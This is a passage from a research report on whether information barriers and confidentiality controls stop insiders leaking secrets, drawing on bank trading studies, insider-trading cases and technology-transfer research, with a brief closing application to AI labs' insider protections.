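Firms don't always enforce the rule that staff must get approval for personal trades. Proskauer reports that the American examiners found most firms compared trades with approvals, but many were worse at tracking or responding to people who repeatedly failed to ask. Some firms had a policy of reversing any trade made without permission, even one they would have approved, and the examiners thought this might be an effective deterrent. Bamford and Gregory (2019), in *FCA Market Watch issue 62*, describe the FCA's concerns about personal trading at British firms. The FCA's *Market Watch 83* (2025), based on reviews of firms that advise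 small and medium-sized companies, reported that some staff traded before getting approval and some compliance teams did not follow up breaches. In some cases, senior people appeared to have consented.

Three of the four tools deal mainly with money or jobs. An employee who tells a friend a secret as a favour, with no gift, trade or job offer involved, might violate only the general duty of confidentiality.

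### What American examiners found in 2012

In September 2012, the SEC's examination staff published a report summarizing how broker-dealers were handling confidential information. It covered 19 firms, including six of the largest (Pinedo, 2012, *Good Walls, Better Compliance*). SEC staff examined those six, and the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, examined the other 13. As a staff report, it was not a legal finding against any firm.

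Barrack and colleagues quote the staff's view that the firms had generally addressed the concerns raised in a 1990 review, through more formal training, better records of wall-crossings and more involvement by compliance staff.

Informal conversation was still a serious weakness. The SEC (2012) reported a "significant amount" of undocumented contact between people who had secrets and people inside and outside the firm who might profit from them. Public-side employees also talked to company insiders and consultants who might have inside information. Firms considered these contacts "too numerous to document", in Proskauer's words, and relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves. The examiners were concerned but made no recommendation.

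They also criticised controls on people above the wall. At some firms, senior executives received inside information with no record, restriction or monitoring, although many of them also managed sales and trading. Other employees received inside information through documented, legitimate discussions, but some firms did not specifically review the trades that followed.

Poor records made it difficult to tell whether the remaining controls worked. Some firms kept no record of which deals they had judged immaterial or why, so nobody could check those judgements later. Others marked suspicious trades as reviewed without explaining why they had cleared them. Some did not review the emails of compliance and IT staff, who can have access to secrets from across the firm, or checked only the names of senders and recipients.

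Like the audits of insider-threat programs, these examinations assessed procedures and did not measure how often secrets escaped.

### More recent reviews

Some of the same problems have turned up since. Using its own evidence from 2019, the FCA reported that some insider lists left out people with access and that a few firms could produce no access logs. In August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), it described a case in which several IT employees could open folders of inside information without the control room tracking them. In another case, committee members had crossed the wall but were missing from the insider list. The FCA presented these as individual instances and planned to find out whether the problem was more widespread. *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated in November, described the FCA's earlier findings as still current.

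Private messaging has become a larger concern. Mondaq reports that since late 2021 more than 100 firms have paid the SEC over $2 billion in total for failing to record and monitor business messages on unauthorised apps. An FCA review of 11 banks found that 41% of breaches of their messaging policies involved staff at director level or above, according to Ashurst. That figure alone doesn't show whether senior staff break the rules more often, because that depends on what share of the banks' staff they make up. But senior staff tend to know more secrets, and junior colleagues may be reluctant to report their breaches.

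The most formal kind of wall-crossing has produced the best results. In 2026 the FCA reviewed 50 large, rapid share sales at five banks. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the banks had told an average of 33 investors about each deal in advance, and that the FCA found no significant control failures, only minor record-keeping errors. The FCA still warned that the risk of a leak rises with the number of investors and the length of the process. Its 2025 review of smaller advisory firms was less reassuring. After an investor's "gatekeeper" agreed to receive a secret, more of the investor's staff would join the email chain with no obvious check on whether they had crossed the wall.

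## Do bank information barriers keep information in?

Bank information barriers sometimes leak, and how well they work seems to depend heavily on how strictly regulators enforce them. From 2012 to 2017, German banks timed trades in their own borrowers' shares suspiciously well, even though the barriers should have kept the borrowers' private news from the banks' traders. In the market for Israeli shekels, currency dealers passed information to investment funds in the same banking groups, but they appear to have stopped after the SEC tightened enforcement in July 2018.

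Researchers inferred all this from trading records, where they looked for the effects of leaks. The examiners in the previous section instead checked whether banks had good procedures.

### Inferring a leak from trades

Researchers cannot observe a banker telling a trader about a deal, so they look for trades that someone probably would not have made without inside information. A bank's compliance staff do the same after a deal is announced.

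One well-timed trade proves little, because traders are sometimes lucky and some days are busy for everyone. A method called difference-in-differences removes part of this noise. It compares a firm that might have received a secret with unrelated firms, both on "event" days, when the bank had something to tell, and on ordinary days:

estimated effect of a leak = (S on event days − S on ordinary days) − (U on event days − U on ordinary days)

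S is the suspected recipient's trading, and U is the unrelated firms' trading. Suppose a bank's currency dealer handles a huge order that is likely to move the exchange rate. The bank also owns an investment fund on the other side of an information barrier.

| Daily trading | Ordinary days | Event days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own fund | $10 million | $16 million | +$6 million |
| Unrelated funds, on average | $12 million | $15 million | +$3 million |

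$6 million − $3 million = $3 million

The unrelated funds traded $3 million more without any help from the dealer, so a busy market probably explains $3 million of the increase at the bank's own fund. The remaining $3 million is the estimated effect of a leak.

This comparison is right only if both groups' trading would have changed by the same amount without a leak. Researchers can't observe that, but they can look at the days just before the event. If the bank's fund was already trading more than usual two days before the dealer's big order, both may have been reacting to something else, such as the same research report.

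A finding of no leak also needs checking, because the method might be too crude to detect a real one. One way to check is to apply the method to firms known to share information and see whether it detects the sharing.

### German banks and their borrowers

A company that wants a loan has to show the bank its finances, and it may tell the bank about a planned takeover long before it tells the public. EU law still lets the bank trade the company's shares, as long as an effective barrier keeps this information from the bank's traders.

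Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023), in *Know Your Customer*, tested whether such barriers work. The July 2026 version of their paper combines loan records from Germany's central bank with trading records from BaFin, the country's financial regulator. It covers 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017, with about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports, profit warnings and takeovers. They treated a bank as a company's main lender if it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans.

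For each event, they calculated every bank's net purchases (shares bought minus shares sold) over the previous two weeks. They compared main lenders with other banks ahead of the same news, and compared each lender's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies in the same industry. The logic is the same as in the fund example, but the differences are between banks and between companies.

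Unscheduled news, such as a surprise profit warning or a special dividend, makes the best test because even a skilled analyst would struggle to predict it. Before bad unscheduled news, main lenders' net sales exceeded other banks' by 0.07 basis points of the company's shares (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). Before good news, main lenders' net purchases, relative to other banks', were 0.20 basis points higher than before bad news. This difference was 0.31 basis points for news that moved the share price by more than 2%, and was not significant for smaller news.

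These amounts are small. The average company in the sample was worth €2.2 billion, so 0.20 basis points comes to about €44,000 of shares. But the 0.20 figure is an average that includes many cases in which a bank did not trade.

The timing of the trades is easier to interpret. Haselmann and colleagues called a bank's trading suspicious if it bought before good news and sold afterwards, or did the reverse around bad news. A bank that traded at random would do this 25% of the time. Around surprising news, banks that were not the main lender did it 25.8% of the time. Being the main lender raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32%.

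A rough calculation turns this into a minimum rate of leaks. Suppose that traders who know the secret always get both trades right, and that the others get them right 25.8% of the time. If *L* is the share of events with a leak:

*L* + (1 − *L*) × 0.258 = 0.320

*L* = 0.062 ÷ 0.742 ≈ 8%

Traders who know a secret may still keep their shares after the news or misjudge how the market will react. If they get both trades right only half the time, *L* rises to about 26%. The calculation covers only cases where the lender traded both before and after surprising news, and it assumes that leaks caused the whole difference.

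Banks also profited from these trades, earning about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading another company's. With an average of 11 such borrowers, that is about €4.4 million a quarter for each lending bank. When Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank and company in periods with and without the lending relationship, the estimate doubled to about €800,000, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

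### Did the traders know secrets, or just know the companies?

Haselmann and colleagues found that a bank's trading advantage disappeared when its lending relationship with a company ended. This suggests that the advantage came from private information obtained through lending. Banks may lend to companies they already understand well, which could help their traders without any leak, but they would not lose that understanding as soon as the lending stopped.

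Trading after new loans supports the same conclusion. A borrower gives its bank fresh information when it applies for a loan. The researchers compared each lender's trades in the same borrower over time and found that the effect before good news was more than three times as large in the quarter after a big new loan as in other quarters.

The study also examined events involving two companies, only one of which borrowed from the bank. Suppose a borrower plans to buy a company that has no loans from the bank. The bank's traders have no special reason to understand the target, but its lending team may know about the offer. Around such events, the probability of suspicious trading in the non-borrower's shares rose by about 20 percentage points. The same banks had no advantage around other news about the non-borrower. General expertise is therefore a poor explanation for the advantage, since it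 appears only when a borrower is involved, although the size of the effect is uncertain because the main test used only 742 observations.

Together, these tests make leaks the most likely explanation. They do not show how any particular secret reached a trader, and an average across 47 banks does not prove that any one of them broke the law.

### How a risk limit can give away a secret

Some of the information may have crossed the barrier without anyone mentioning it. German and EU rules require banks to manage risk centrally, so a bank's risk staff are among the people who see both its loans and its trading positions. Suppose the traders have bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending team learns that another company is about to make a generous takeover offer for the borrower. The risk staff can't tell the traders about the offer, but they can lower the limit on the bet. If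 a trader then has to buy back shares in that company, they may guess that good news is coming.

Haselmann and colleagues could not see the limits, so they looked at how traders handled existing positions. Before good surprises, lenders that had bet against a borrower bought an extra 0.81 basis points of its shares, compared with 0.04 for lenders with no position. Before bad surprises, lenders that owned shares in the borrower sold an extra 0.25 basis points, while lenders with no position did not significantly bet against it.

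Risk limits would produce this pattern, but so would a direct tip, since a trader who hears bad news about a company will want to sell its shares. Risk limits also don't easily explain why lenders that already owned shares in a borrower bought more before good news, since this increased their exposure. If leaks caused those purchases, at least some information probably travelled another way, such as in a conversation between a loan officer and a trader.

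The risk-limit explanation is troubling because it means information could leak without anyone being disloyal or careless. The risk staff would be doing what banking law requires, and the trader would only be obeying a limit. Training people to keep secrets would not solve the problem, because the limit itself would reveal some information.

### Signs of disguise

Other patterns look more deliberate. Main lenders were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely than other banks to build suspicious positions through many trades. Banks also changed how they traded a company's shares when they started or stopped lending to it. Investors often split up orders to avoid moving the price, so small trades alone don't suggest wrongdoing. But it is harder to find an innocent reason for a bank to start splitting its orders for a company's shares just as it gains access to the company's secrets.

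The trading advantage also disappeared when the news moved the share price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin described in its annual reports from 2012 to 2017 involved price changes above that level. Traders may have avoided the events most likely to attract attention, or companies may have hidden their biggest surprises even from their banks.

Other market participants seem to have been suspicious. Main lenders got worse prices when trading their borrowers' shares off-exchange, where each side knows who the other is. The difference was more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before large positive surprises, the lenders were more likely to buy on exchanges, where trading is anonymous.

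This evidence weakens the idea that all the leaks were accidents, though it doesn't prove intent. A trader who was only following a new risk limit would have little reason to hide it.

### Currency dealers and their sister funds

The strongest evidence that barriers can hold comes from the foreign exchange market. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) studied trades in Israeli shekels to see whether currency dealers shared information with investment funds in the same banking group. Dealers learn a lot from their clients' orders, and a fund that knew about a large order could profit from it.

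The shekel market is unusually useful for research because a bank that reports its trades accurately would not be giving its enforcer evidence against it. Banks report their trades to the Bank of Israel, but Israeli regulators do not enforce information barriers. Foreign regulators enforce them, mainly the SEC, whose rules apply to every banking group in the study.

In their 2024 draft, Lee and colleagues looked at days when a firm made a trade in its top 0.1% by value. They assumed that such trades signal valuable information, and supported this by showing that small and medium-sized trades produced no similar response. This table shows how much more various funds traded on those days than unrelated funds did, in standard deviations of a firm's daily trading volume.

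| Who traded, and who might have heard | Barrier between them? | Extra trading |
|---|---|---|
| A dealer, and a fund in the same banking group | Yes | None detected |
| A dealer, and a fund that is a regular client | No | 0.76 |
| A fund, and another fund in the same banking group | No | 1.80 |

The regular clients serve as a check on the method because earlier research had found that dealers share information with them. The method detected this sharing even though Lee and colleagues excluded any client that traded with the dealer on that day or the next five trading days. The sister funds show that firms in the same group readily share information when no barrier separates them.

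The draft's data began in 2019, so it could show that the barriers held from then on but not whether they had held earlier. The latest version goes back to 2018 and covers 25 million trades. Nathan announced in September 2026 that the *Journal of Financial Economics* had accepted it. According to Nathan's summary, dealers shared information with both sister funds and regular clients before July 2018. When the SEC tightened enforcement that month, dealers stopped sharing information with sister funds but continued sharing it with clients. Strict enforcement eliminated 99.0% of the profits that sister funds had made on event days.

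That change is more informative than the earlier finding of no leak. The same kinds of firm were trading in the same market, and American law had required barriers for 30 years. Dealers also kept sharing information with clients, which suggests they still had some worth passing on. Something else might have changed in July 2018, but it would have to be something that removed the sister funds' advantage without removing that of regular clients.

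The barrier closed one route for information, but dealers continued to give it away through another that regulators had not closed. Prices also took longer to reflect new information, and trading became cheaper for sister funds but more expensive for other funds. Sister funds may have traded more cheaply because other dealers no longer feared that these funds knew something the dealers did not. The same fear may be why German lenders got worse prices.

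### What the shekel study could miss

The method detects a leak only if the recipient trades more shekels soon afterwards. In the 2024 draft, Lee and colleagues followed each firm for five trading days after a large trade, because they expected currency information to lose its value quickly. A fund could escape detection by using a tip in another market or by cancelling a trade it had planned.

A small leak could also be lost in the noise. The 2024 draft could rule out an event-day increase in sister funds' trading only if it was above 0.53 standard deviations:

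0.53 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 70%

The data were therefore compatible with a leak that had up to 70% of the effect seen among regular clients. The 99% fall in profits in the latest version is stronger evidence, since it suggests any remaining leaks earned the funds very little on those days.

One result in the 2024 draft suggested that information did leak. When both the dealer and its sister fund specialised in currency swaps, the fund's trading rose by almost two standard deviations. The draft tested many subgroups, so this result could be due to chance, and the researchers have since revised the paper. But even when the average effect is close to zero, barriers may leak at a few firms.

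### Analysts, advisers and a mostly negative result

Most earlier research also found leaks. Lee and colleagues list nine studies, all using data from 2013 or earlier, and eight of the nine found evidence that barriers had failed. For example, Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the same financial group as the fund.

Leaks can also show up in analysts' forecasts. *Do Bank Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending*, a summary of research by Chen and Martin (2011), reports that analysts who worked for banks made more accurate earnings forecasts for companies that borrowed from those banks. Their advantage was larger when the borrower had more undisclosed bad news, as a leak would produce. It existed only when the bank had led the group of lenders, not when it had just joined the group. A lead bank usually has the closest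 contact with the borrower, so its analysts would have more to gain from talking to their lending colleagues.

A study by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) is the exception. According to Haselmann and colleagues, it examined investment banks that advised companies on deals, and looked for well-timed trades by the banks' clients and market-making desks, which buy and sell shares to serve customers. It found little evidence that either group traded on inside information before takeovers or earnings announcements.

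Griffin and his co-authors used records of individual trades and argued that this cast doubt on studies based on less detailed data, typically funds' quarterly reports. A quarterly report may show that a fund bought shares in a takeover target, but not whether it bought them before or after the announcement. This criticism is fair for much of the older evidence, but it does not apply to Haselmann and colleagues, who also used records of individual trades and still found signs of leaks.

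Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, proposed that regulators use this kind of analysis. He argued that statistics can rule out luck and superior skill as explanations for a financial group's unusual trading profits, but acknowledged limits to the approach. Testing many innocent trading desks would produce many false positives, as in insider-threat screening, so the tests would be more useful for choosing which desks to investigate than for establishing guilt.

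Regulators also need to see loan and trading records together. In Germany, one agency held the loan records and another held the trading records, and nobody had previously linked them for supervision. A supervisor with only the trading records could not have seen that a bank's trades did better when it was also the lender.

### Why did some barriers hold?

The studies looked at different secrets and different recipients, so they do not really contradict each other.

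| Study | Secret | Possible recipient | Data | Signs of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haselmann and colleagues | Borrowers' private news | The bank's own traders | 2012–2017 | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, latest version | Dealers' knowledge of the currency market | Funds in the same group | 2018–2024 | Yes until July 2018, then no |
| Chen and Martin | Borrowers' private news | The bank's analysts | 2011 or earlier | Yes, if the bank led the loan |
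| Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu | Clients' deals and earnings | The adviser's other clients and market-making desks | 2012 or earlier | Little |

Enforcement is the best-supported explanation, because the shekel study covers the same market before and after a change. Lee and colleagues suggest that timing could also explain the difference from Germany, since the United States was still phasing in its post-crisis financial reforms between 2012 and 2017. This would apply most directly to banks with American operations, and less to a German bank supervised mainly in Germany.

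National rules also affected how much banks could gain from a leak. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States banned banks with insured deposits from most trading on their own account. The EU considered a similar ban but chose to rely on barriers, so German banks could still lend to a company while trading its shares for their own profit. In the study by Griffin and his co-authors, the advisers' clients would have kept most of the profit from a tip, so the banks had less reason to share one. Reward alone cannot explain the shekel result, however, because sister funds could still have profited from tips after July 2018.

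The type of secret probably matters too. A coming profit warning can stay valuable for weeks, so a trader has time to build a position through small purchases. News of a large currency order may be useful for only a few days, so a fund has to act quickly and is easier to catch. The routes also differ, because a bank's risk staff set limits for its own traders but may have less influence over a fund that invests other people's money.

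No study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. One barrier seems to have worked once regulators enforced it, but a bank can also have a barrier for years while information passes through it.

### Talk that leads to no trade

None of these studies measures conversations that nobody acts on. If a banker tells her husband that a client is about to buy a rival and he does nothing, the information has leaked but the trading records are unchanged. If he buys shares through his own account, the German study still misses the leak because it covers only trades by banks. A trader who hears good news and decides to keep shares he had planned to sell also makes no suspicious purchase.

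Chen and Martin come closest to measuring whether people pass on information, because an analyst can reveal what he knows in a forecast without buying anything. But their data leave out a colleague who hears the same news and never publishes a forecast that researchers can compare with the company's results.

The most encouraging result has at least two possible explanations. After July 2018, dealers may have stopped telling their sister funds about large orders, or they may have kept telling them while the funds became afraid to trade on what they heard. The trading records would look much the same in either case. The difference may matter little to a financial regulator, whose main aim is to prevent unfair trading, but it matters a great deal to an AI lab protecting a capability finding, which can do harm as soon as the wrong person knows it.

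## Do friendships and professional ties carry secrets past formal controls?

Secrets often pass between friends, relatives and colleagues, even when the law forbids it. The motive is much harder to establish because loyalty is rarely the only explanation. In most well-documented cases, the insider could also have expected a favour, a better job or a profit in return.

Unlike trading records, American insider-trading cases can often show who talked to whom, because investigators collect phone records and describe in court documents how the people involved knew each other.

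### Who tips whom

*Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) reconstructs 183 insider-trading networks from more than 5,000 pages of documents on cases that the SEC and the US Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. The networks included 622 people, who passed on 1,139 tips and made $928 million in illegal profits. About half of the secrets were about mergers and a quarter were about company earnings.

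A single tip can spread through a long chain of friends and business contacts. In March 2007 a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned through his job that another company would buy the software firm Kronos. According to the case documents, he told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day. She told two former business associates and two friends, and one of those friends told another. The last person in the chain was six links from the analyst. When the companies announced the deal nine days later, the group had made $2.9 million.

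Ahern sorted 461 pairs of tippers and recipients by their relationship. Some pairs had more than one tie, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Relationship | All pairs | First link from the source | Fourth link or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 35% | 42% | 19% |
| Family | 23% | 25% | 12% |
| Business | 35% | 28% | 66% |
| None listed | 21% | 21% | 12% |

About 57% of all pairs were relatives or friends, and only four pairs were both. Many of the pairs with no listed relationship came from firms that paid industry experts to talk to investors. Personal ties were most common at the start of a chain, where the original insider decided whether to talk at all. Professional investors became the majority of recipients only after three links, on average. The original insiders waited 12 days on average before telling anyone, while people four or more links away usually passed on the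 tip the same day.

Someone who bought when the insider first learned the secret and held until the announcement would have earned an average of 35% in 21 trading days. The typical trader made about $72,000 per tip.

Ahern's sample contains only people the authorities found, and he thinks it over-represents those who made many large trades. Like the studies of trading records, it misses tips that nobody traded on. The legal documents may also exaggerate the role of friendship, because lawyers describe relationships partly to support their allegations, and American law gives them a reason to emphasise close ones.

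Ahern searched a public-records database for the tippers' relatives and associates to see who had not been tipped. Relatives overall were less likely than other associates to receive a tip. Brothers and fathers were about as likely as associates, but wives, sisters and in-laws were less likely. Ahern notes that these relatives may have heard the news and not traded, or traded and not been caught, so the finding doesn't show that insiders kept secrets from them.

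### Fund managers and their old universities

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008), in *The Small World of Investing*, looked for the effects of social ties across a whole industry instead of among people already under suspicion. For 1,648 American investment funds from 1990 to 2006, they identified each manager's holdings in companies whose chief executive, finance chief or chairman had attended the same university as the manager. They then compared those holdings with the manager's others.

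| Tie between fund manager and company official | Share of fund assets | Extra return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Same university | 6.28% | 2.64 percentage points |
| Same university and type of degree | 2.86% | 2.80 |
| Same university at the same time | 0.46% | 5.69 |
| All three | 0.22% | 7.84 |

The advantage was largest where the two people were most likely to have met. But it applied to so little money that it hardly affected the funds' overall performance:

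7.84% × 0.22% ≈ 0.017%

On a fund of $1 billion, that is about $170,000 a year.

The managers may have chosen well without learning any secret, because a former classmate may be a good judge of whether a chief executive is competent. Familiarity alone explains the results poorly, although people do tend to invest in what they know. The managers held less of their classmates' companies than the market as a whole did, and for the closest ties, the companies they chose beat the ones they passed over by 6.84 percentage points a year. For those ties, 91% of the advantage came on days with company news, as it would if the managers had known the news beforehand. A good judge of executives might also profit on such days, because that is when a company's good management becomes visible. Cohen and colleagues could not completely rule out better judgment of executives, familiarity, or easier access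 to ordinary, lawful information through a shared background.

In October 2000, an SEC rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure restricted companies from giving important information to selected investors and analysts before the public. The rule limited access to company news without affecting how well people could judge a former classmate, so it helps to separate the effects of the two. Among fund managers with the closest ties, the advantage fell from 8.51 to 6.61 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Among analysts who recommend shares to investors, it almost disappeared. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell‐Side School Ties*, found that before the rule, analysts' recommendations earned up to 9.36% more per year when they shared a university with a senior official at the company, and almost nothing extra afterwards. The advantage persisted in the United Kingdom,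 where the rules did not change.

Lauren Cohen summarized the effect of the rule by saying it "basically squashed" the flow of information through these ties, as quoted in IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010). The evidence on analysts supports him, and it also suggests that company officials had been passing useful information to people from their old universities and that many stopped when the rules changed. It does not show that they were friends, since two people can spend the same years at Harvard without meeting.

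### When is a tip to a friend a crime?

Under American law, a tip can be illegal even if the insider is not paid for it. The main case concerned Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst. A former employee of the insurance company Equity Funding told him that the company was committing fraud. Dirks investigated and talked to his clients, some of whom sold their shares before the public found out. The SEC censured him, although it recognised that he had helped expose the fraud.

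In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Dirks v. SEC* that Dirks had done nothing unlawful. Whether an insider breaches a duty to shareholders by disclosing information depends largely on whether the insider benefits personally. The employees who talked to Dirks wanted to expose a fraud, so they had not breached their duty, and he could not have taken part in a breach.

The court added that an insider can also benefit by making a gift. Giving confidential information to "a trading relative or friend" resembles trading on it and giving away the profits (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2016), so the law treats the insider as if he had made the money himself.

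In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York narrowed this rule in *United States v. Newman* by requiring a close relationship that produced at least a potential gain "of a pecuniary or similarly valuable nature" for the insider. Two years later the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Salman v. United States*. Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, had told his brother Michael about coming deals, and Michael had told Bassam Salman, his friend and Maher's brother-in-law. Salman, who made more than $1.5 million according to FindLaw, argued that Maher had received no money or property for the tips. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction, because a gift of inside information to a relative who trades on it is enough.

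The opinion in *Salman* describes a leak that came unusually close to being motivated by family loyalty alone. Michael called Maher and said he needed a favour. Maher offered him money, but Michael asked for information instead, and Maher told him about an acquisition.

Bainbridge (2016), a law professor at UCLA, pointed out that the ruling left harder questions open. Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, argues that courts and prosecutors have stretched "personal benefit" so far that in several situations, including gifts, the insider need not receive anything. If he is right, the test no longer distinguishes an insider who wants something in return from one who only wants to help.

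A recipient of a tip is liable for insider trading only if he knows that the insider breached a duty, and someone at the end of a long chain may not know. The rule also covers only trading. An evaluator at an AI lab who tells a friend about a test result may be breaking her contract, but she has not committed insider trading if nobody buys or sells shares because of it.

### Morgan Stanley's favoured investors

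Morgan Stanley employees leaked secrets to outsiders they favoured, and the bank profited too. In January 2024 it agreed to pay more than $249 million to settle the resulting charges, according to the SEC (2024).

The case concerned block trades, in which a large shareholder privately sells a large block of shares to a bank at a discount and the bank resells them to investors. Sellers want secrecy because the share price may fall if investors learn of the sale in advance. The bank wants to be sure of finding buyers because it loses money if the price drops while it still owns the shares.

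Between 2018 and 2021, the head of the Morgan Stanley desk that handled these trades and a senior colleague told certain hedge funds about sales they had promised to keep secret. The funds sold the shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying replacements more cheaply, and then bought the replacements from the bank at a discount. Because the bank already had buyers, it took less risk and could offer sellers a more competitive price. It made a profit of $138 million from 28 such trades, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024).

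In May 2021, an investment firm was planning to sell about 10 million shares in Star Bulk, a shipping company. A Morgan Stanley banker had warned colleagues that the seller was "VERY focused on confidentiality", but the head of the desk kept the founder of a New York hedge fund informed almost daily. The fund had never traded Star Bulk, but it sold more than 1.3 million shares short in the week before the deal. The price fell by almost 7% in one day and the seller postponed the sale. When the seller later asked whether someone had leaked the plan, the head of the desk denied it. Morgan Stanley made about $3.7 million when the sale went through.

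The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* describes close relationships between the desk and some of its contacts. The head of the desk promised one trader enough shares to cover his short sales, which the two men called "protecting" him. That trader was sharing a holiday rental with the other Morgan Stanley employee during one of the deals. Another investor said he would be "at the kiddie table" without the help he received. But each side was also making money from the other, and that motive explains almost everything the friendships would.

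Morgan Stanley had the usual controls on paper. Its policy barred staff from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, including relatives, unless the recipient was obliged to keep it secret. Every employee certified compliance with the code of conduct each year, and both men received annual training on the policy. The bank told sellers that its information barriers were a reason to trust it with their plans.

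The SEC found that the bank had failed to enforce the barriers between its private and public sides. The block-trading desk was on the private side, but it asked traders on the public side for help with pricing. For some types of block trade, it usually asked without a formal wall-crossing, so those traders were not bound by the restrictions on people who know a secret. They sold some of the same shares short while the desk was still negotiating. The bank's surveillance flagged one such position, but compliance staff reviewed the alert almost a year later and cleared it on mistaken grounds. The Justice Department added that the bank had no system for recording promises of confidentiality, so staff could not be sure which promises their colleagues had made.

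Morgan Stanley dismissed both men and tightened its rules. Staff must now log any confidentiality obligation to a seller and generally need approval before discussing that company's shares with investors.

The leaks ran from 2018 to August 2021. During some of those years, stricter SEC enforcement seems to have stopped currency dealers from tipping sister funds within their own banks, but it evidently did not stop senior staff at another bank from calling outside clients.

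### Engineers who help their rivals

In engineering, passing information to a competitor can be normal and even useful to the employer. For *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), the economist Eric von Hippel interviewed plant managers and engineers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. He found that staff at almost every firm he studied traded technical know-how with other firms, including direct competitors. Some firms trained a rival's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

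In this informal trade, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference, who would decide whether to help. Engineers were willing to share know-how that was useful but not vital, or that the caller could have worked out independently, but they kept back what gave their own firm an important advantage. Nobody kept accounts, but engineers who received help were expected to return it, and those who didn't could expect less help next time.

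Von Hippel used a version of the prisoner's dilemma to explain why sharing techniques with a rival can pay. Suppose two firms each have one useful technique. Each technique is worth $100,000 to a firm that uses it, plus another $30,000 if the other firm doesn't use it.

| | Value to firm A | Value to firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Neither shares | $130,000 | $130,000 |
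| Only A shares | $100,000 | $230,000 |

Firm B does best in any single exchange if it takes A's technique and gives nothing back. But this gains it only $30,000, and if A then refuses to trade, B loses $70,000 in every later round. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the firms expect to keep dealing with each other. Secrecy is the better choice when exclusivity is worth more than use. If being the only user added $130,000, each firm would get $230,000 by keeping its technique secret and only $200,000 by trading.

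Stephan Schrader tested this account in *Informal Technology Transfer between Firms* (1991), a survey of technical managers in the American specialty steel and minimill industry. Their decisions mostly fit it. Managers were more willing to share information when the other person was likely to offer something useful in return and could have found the information elsewhere. They were less willing when the firms competed directly or the information mattered to that competition. Schrader concluded that such exchanges could serve the employer's economic interests. But the managers were describing their own decisions, and few would admit to giving away something important.

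An AI researcher who helps a former teammate with a routine bug may be trading know-how as the steel engineers did. A major training technique is different, because a lab may gain more from keeping it to itself than from anything a rival could offer in exchange. The steel engineers also understood the value of what they traded, whereas someone with a finding about a dangerous capability may not know what it is worth or who could misuse it. Von Hippel's calculation does not count harm to people outside the two firms.

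### What employees take with them

People also carry knowledge to new employers. The law affects how often they move, most clearly through non-compete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from joining a rival. California generally does not enforce these agreements. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in California's technology clusters than in similar clusters elsewhere. Workers in other Californian industries did not move unusually often, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

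Michigan provides a better test because in 1985 it repealed its ban on enforcing non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors there with inventors in states whose law stayed the same. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, especially those with narrow technical specialities.

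Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied semiconductor patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on, and found that engineers' moves between firms helped to spread knowledge locally, particularly in Silicon Valley. This does not mean that the engineers stole anything, since skills and general experience belong to the person who has them, and patents are public. Staff who move between AI labs can also spread knowledge without stealing anything.

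Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale came closer to isolating personal relationships in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2006), which examined citations to work that inventors produced after moving to another city. Inventors in the old city cited this work about 50% more than they would have if the person had never lived there. A new job can't explain this pattern, because the knowledge flowed back to people the inventor had left behind, but old relationships probably can. However, the study measured attention to published inventions, which may work differently from a willingness to reveal secrets.

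### Loyalty or something in return?

Ahern suggests that people may use secrets to win favour with those of higher status. In his 41 pairs of a boss and a subordinate, the subordinate gave the tip 63% of the time. In his 20 pairs of a parent and a child, the child gave it about 70% of the time. These samples are small, and a child who tips a parent may simply be grateful. About a third of the friends in his data also had a business relationship, so the same tip could help both a friendship and a career.

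The steel engineers' motives are just as mixed. A person who answers a colleague's call may like him, enjoy being asked and expect help in return. Schrader's results show that the prospect of a return mattered, but they don't rule out that friendship mattered too. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare disclosures to close friends who could offer nothing with disclosures to acquaintances who could offer a lot. Court documents are poorly suited to this because either a gift or a payment can satisfy the legal test, so prosecutors have little need to establish which motive was stronger.

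The speaker and the listener can also have different motives. Maher Kara, a banker, wanted to help his brother, who wanted information he could profit from. Investigators could trace the profits even though Maher had received none.

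## What insider protections do frontier labs have now?

The best-developed insider protections at AI labs guard model weights. A lab can keep the weights on a few secure computers, require two people to approve access to them, and limit how fast data can leave. None of this stops an evaluator from telling a friend what a model can do. Security researchers have proposed measures that might help, such as reporting close relationships and keeping sensitive projects apart, but there is little public evidence of how far any lab has adopted them.

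### Five levels of security

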